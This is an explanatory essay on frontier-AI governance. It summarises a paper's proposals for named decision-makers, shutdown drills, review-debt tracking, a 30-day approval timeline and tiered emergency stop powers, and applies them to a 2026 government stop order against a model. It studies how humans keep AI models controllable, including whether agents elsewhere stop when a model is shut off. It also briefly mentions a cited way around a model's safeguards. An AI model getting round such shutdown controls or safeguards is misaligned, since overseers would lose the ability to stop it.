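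Even a well-designed division of powers may exist only on paper. To check for this, *Who Can Say No?*, by Rosenbacke and colleagues, proposes that anyone who builds, funds, regulates or uses frontier AI publicly answer three questions. Who inside the organization can say no, and who answers for saying yes? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

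Each answer has to include a named person, a date, a number that outsiders can measure, and a power to stop that someone has used or tested under independent observation. An organization that has never tested this power may say so instead. The HFEA's 2016 decision does well on the first three, because the minutes give the members' names, the date and the standards for clinics, but they don't mention any test of the power to stop. The US government's action against Claude Fable 5 showed that officials could take a model out of use, but they published no measurable standard.

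The main weakness of dividing the powers is that it makes blame easier to avoid. Naming a person responsible for the decision helps, but it can also make that person too cautious, like a surgeon who keeps death rates low by turning away the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore propose that reviewers check whether the person disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, instead of judging the decision by how it turned out.

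The case for testing in advance whether an AI model can be shut off comes partly from banking. The Swiss financial regulator had broad powers over Credit Suisse and used many of them, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. An AI regulator could hold drills in which a developer shuts a model off for some users while examiners time the shutdown and check whether agents running elsewhere stop too.

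Developers would also publish how long each new generation of model takes to build and to check. Build time runs from the start of training until the model is ready for release. Checking time is how long an independent team with full access takes to finish a review that it defined in advance. Comparing the two gives only a warning sign, because checking need not be faster than building and a quick review can be a bad one. The greater concern is what Rosenbacke and colleagues call review debt, which builds up when a developer starts on the next model before anyone has resolved the problems of the last. Suppose a developer releases a model every 60 days and its only review team needs 75 days for each. The team falls another 15 days behind with every model and is 90 days behind after six.

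At first, *Who Can Say No?* asks only for publication, which one developer could begin without waiting for its rivals. Contracts would later give outsiders the power to stop a model, and laws would make the arrangement last. Publication alone would not have prevented any release. Three of the paper's authors also work on tools for reviewing decisions of this kind, so they have some stake in the idea. Still, the four requirements are easy to meet, and an organization that can't name anyone with the power to say no probably has no such person.

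### A model due in 30 days

Suppose a developer wants to release a model through its own servers in 30 days. That is enough time for a serious decision only if others have already done most of the work. The legislature must have set the acceptable risk and decided how many bodies must agree. The examiners must have published their tests and pass marks, and must have followed the model during training. Each body must have named the person who decides and a substitute. The developer must have shown in a drill that it can shut the model down.

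| Days | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | The examiners check that the application is complete. They may return it once. |
| 3–16 | They test the final model, and the other bodies run their own checks. |
| 17–21 | The examiners share their findings, and the developer replies. |
| 22–24 | Each body records its estimate and reasons before seeing the others'. |
| 25–28 | The bodies compare their estimates and vote. |
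| 29–30 | The regulator publishes the decision, any conditions and any dissent. |

If the examiners find something they can't explain, the regulator could extend the deadline once, by another 30 days, and say what it needs to find out.

The law also has to settle what happens if day 30 passes without a decision. Under OpenAI's plan, the developer could go ahead. Suppose the regulator misses one deadline in ten and one application in twenty is for a harmful model. Missed deadlines would then lead to a harmful release in one application out of 200. If the four bodies' errors were independent and three votes were enough for approval, mistaken approvals would do so in only about one out of 1,600. Missed deadlines would therefore cause almost nine out of ten harmful releases.

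If a regulator does not rule on a new frontier model in time, the application should be treated as refused. But the regulator could then block a model by doing nothing, and nobody would have to defend the refusal. To prevent this, an undecided application could go automatically to a second panel, which would have ten days to rule and to publish the reason for the delay. A small update to an approved model could go ahead if the regulator has not ruled in time, provided the developer can still withdraw the update.

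Emergencies need faster rules, and different people should be able to stop a system for different lengths of time.

| Who may stop the system | On what basis | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Its own judgment | As long as it likes |
| A named duty officer at the regulator | Credible evidence of grave harm | 72 hours |
| A panel that excludes the duty officer | A hearing with the developer | 14 more days |
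| The regulator's full board | Published reasons, open to appeal in court | 30 days at a time, with a new finding each time |

Only an independent body should be able to extend a short emergency stop, as Rosenbacke and colleagues advise. They also want a fast right of appeal and a public record of every override. A stop should end unless that body renews it, because otherwise an official could keep a system out of use indefinitely without ever proving a danger. The body should have to meet within the first 72 hours, so that a stop does not expire during a real danger because the body was slow to act.

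Under these rules, the duty officer's order against Claude Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, would have lapsed on June 15 unless a panel had heard Anthropic and extended it. An extension would have expired on June 29, and a longer stop would have required published reasons. The government actually lifted its controls on June 30. According to Perez, it had justified them by citing a way around the model's safeguards but disclosed no specific national-security finding.

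Restarting a system also needs rules. Anthropic's models returned in stages, but existing rules on stopping AI barely cover restarts. Every order to stop a system should therefore specify what the developer must show before the system may run again, and whether some users may regain access before others.
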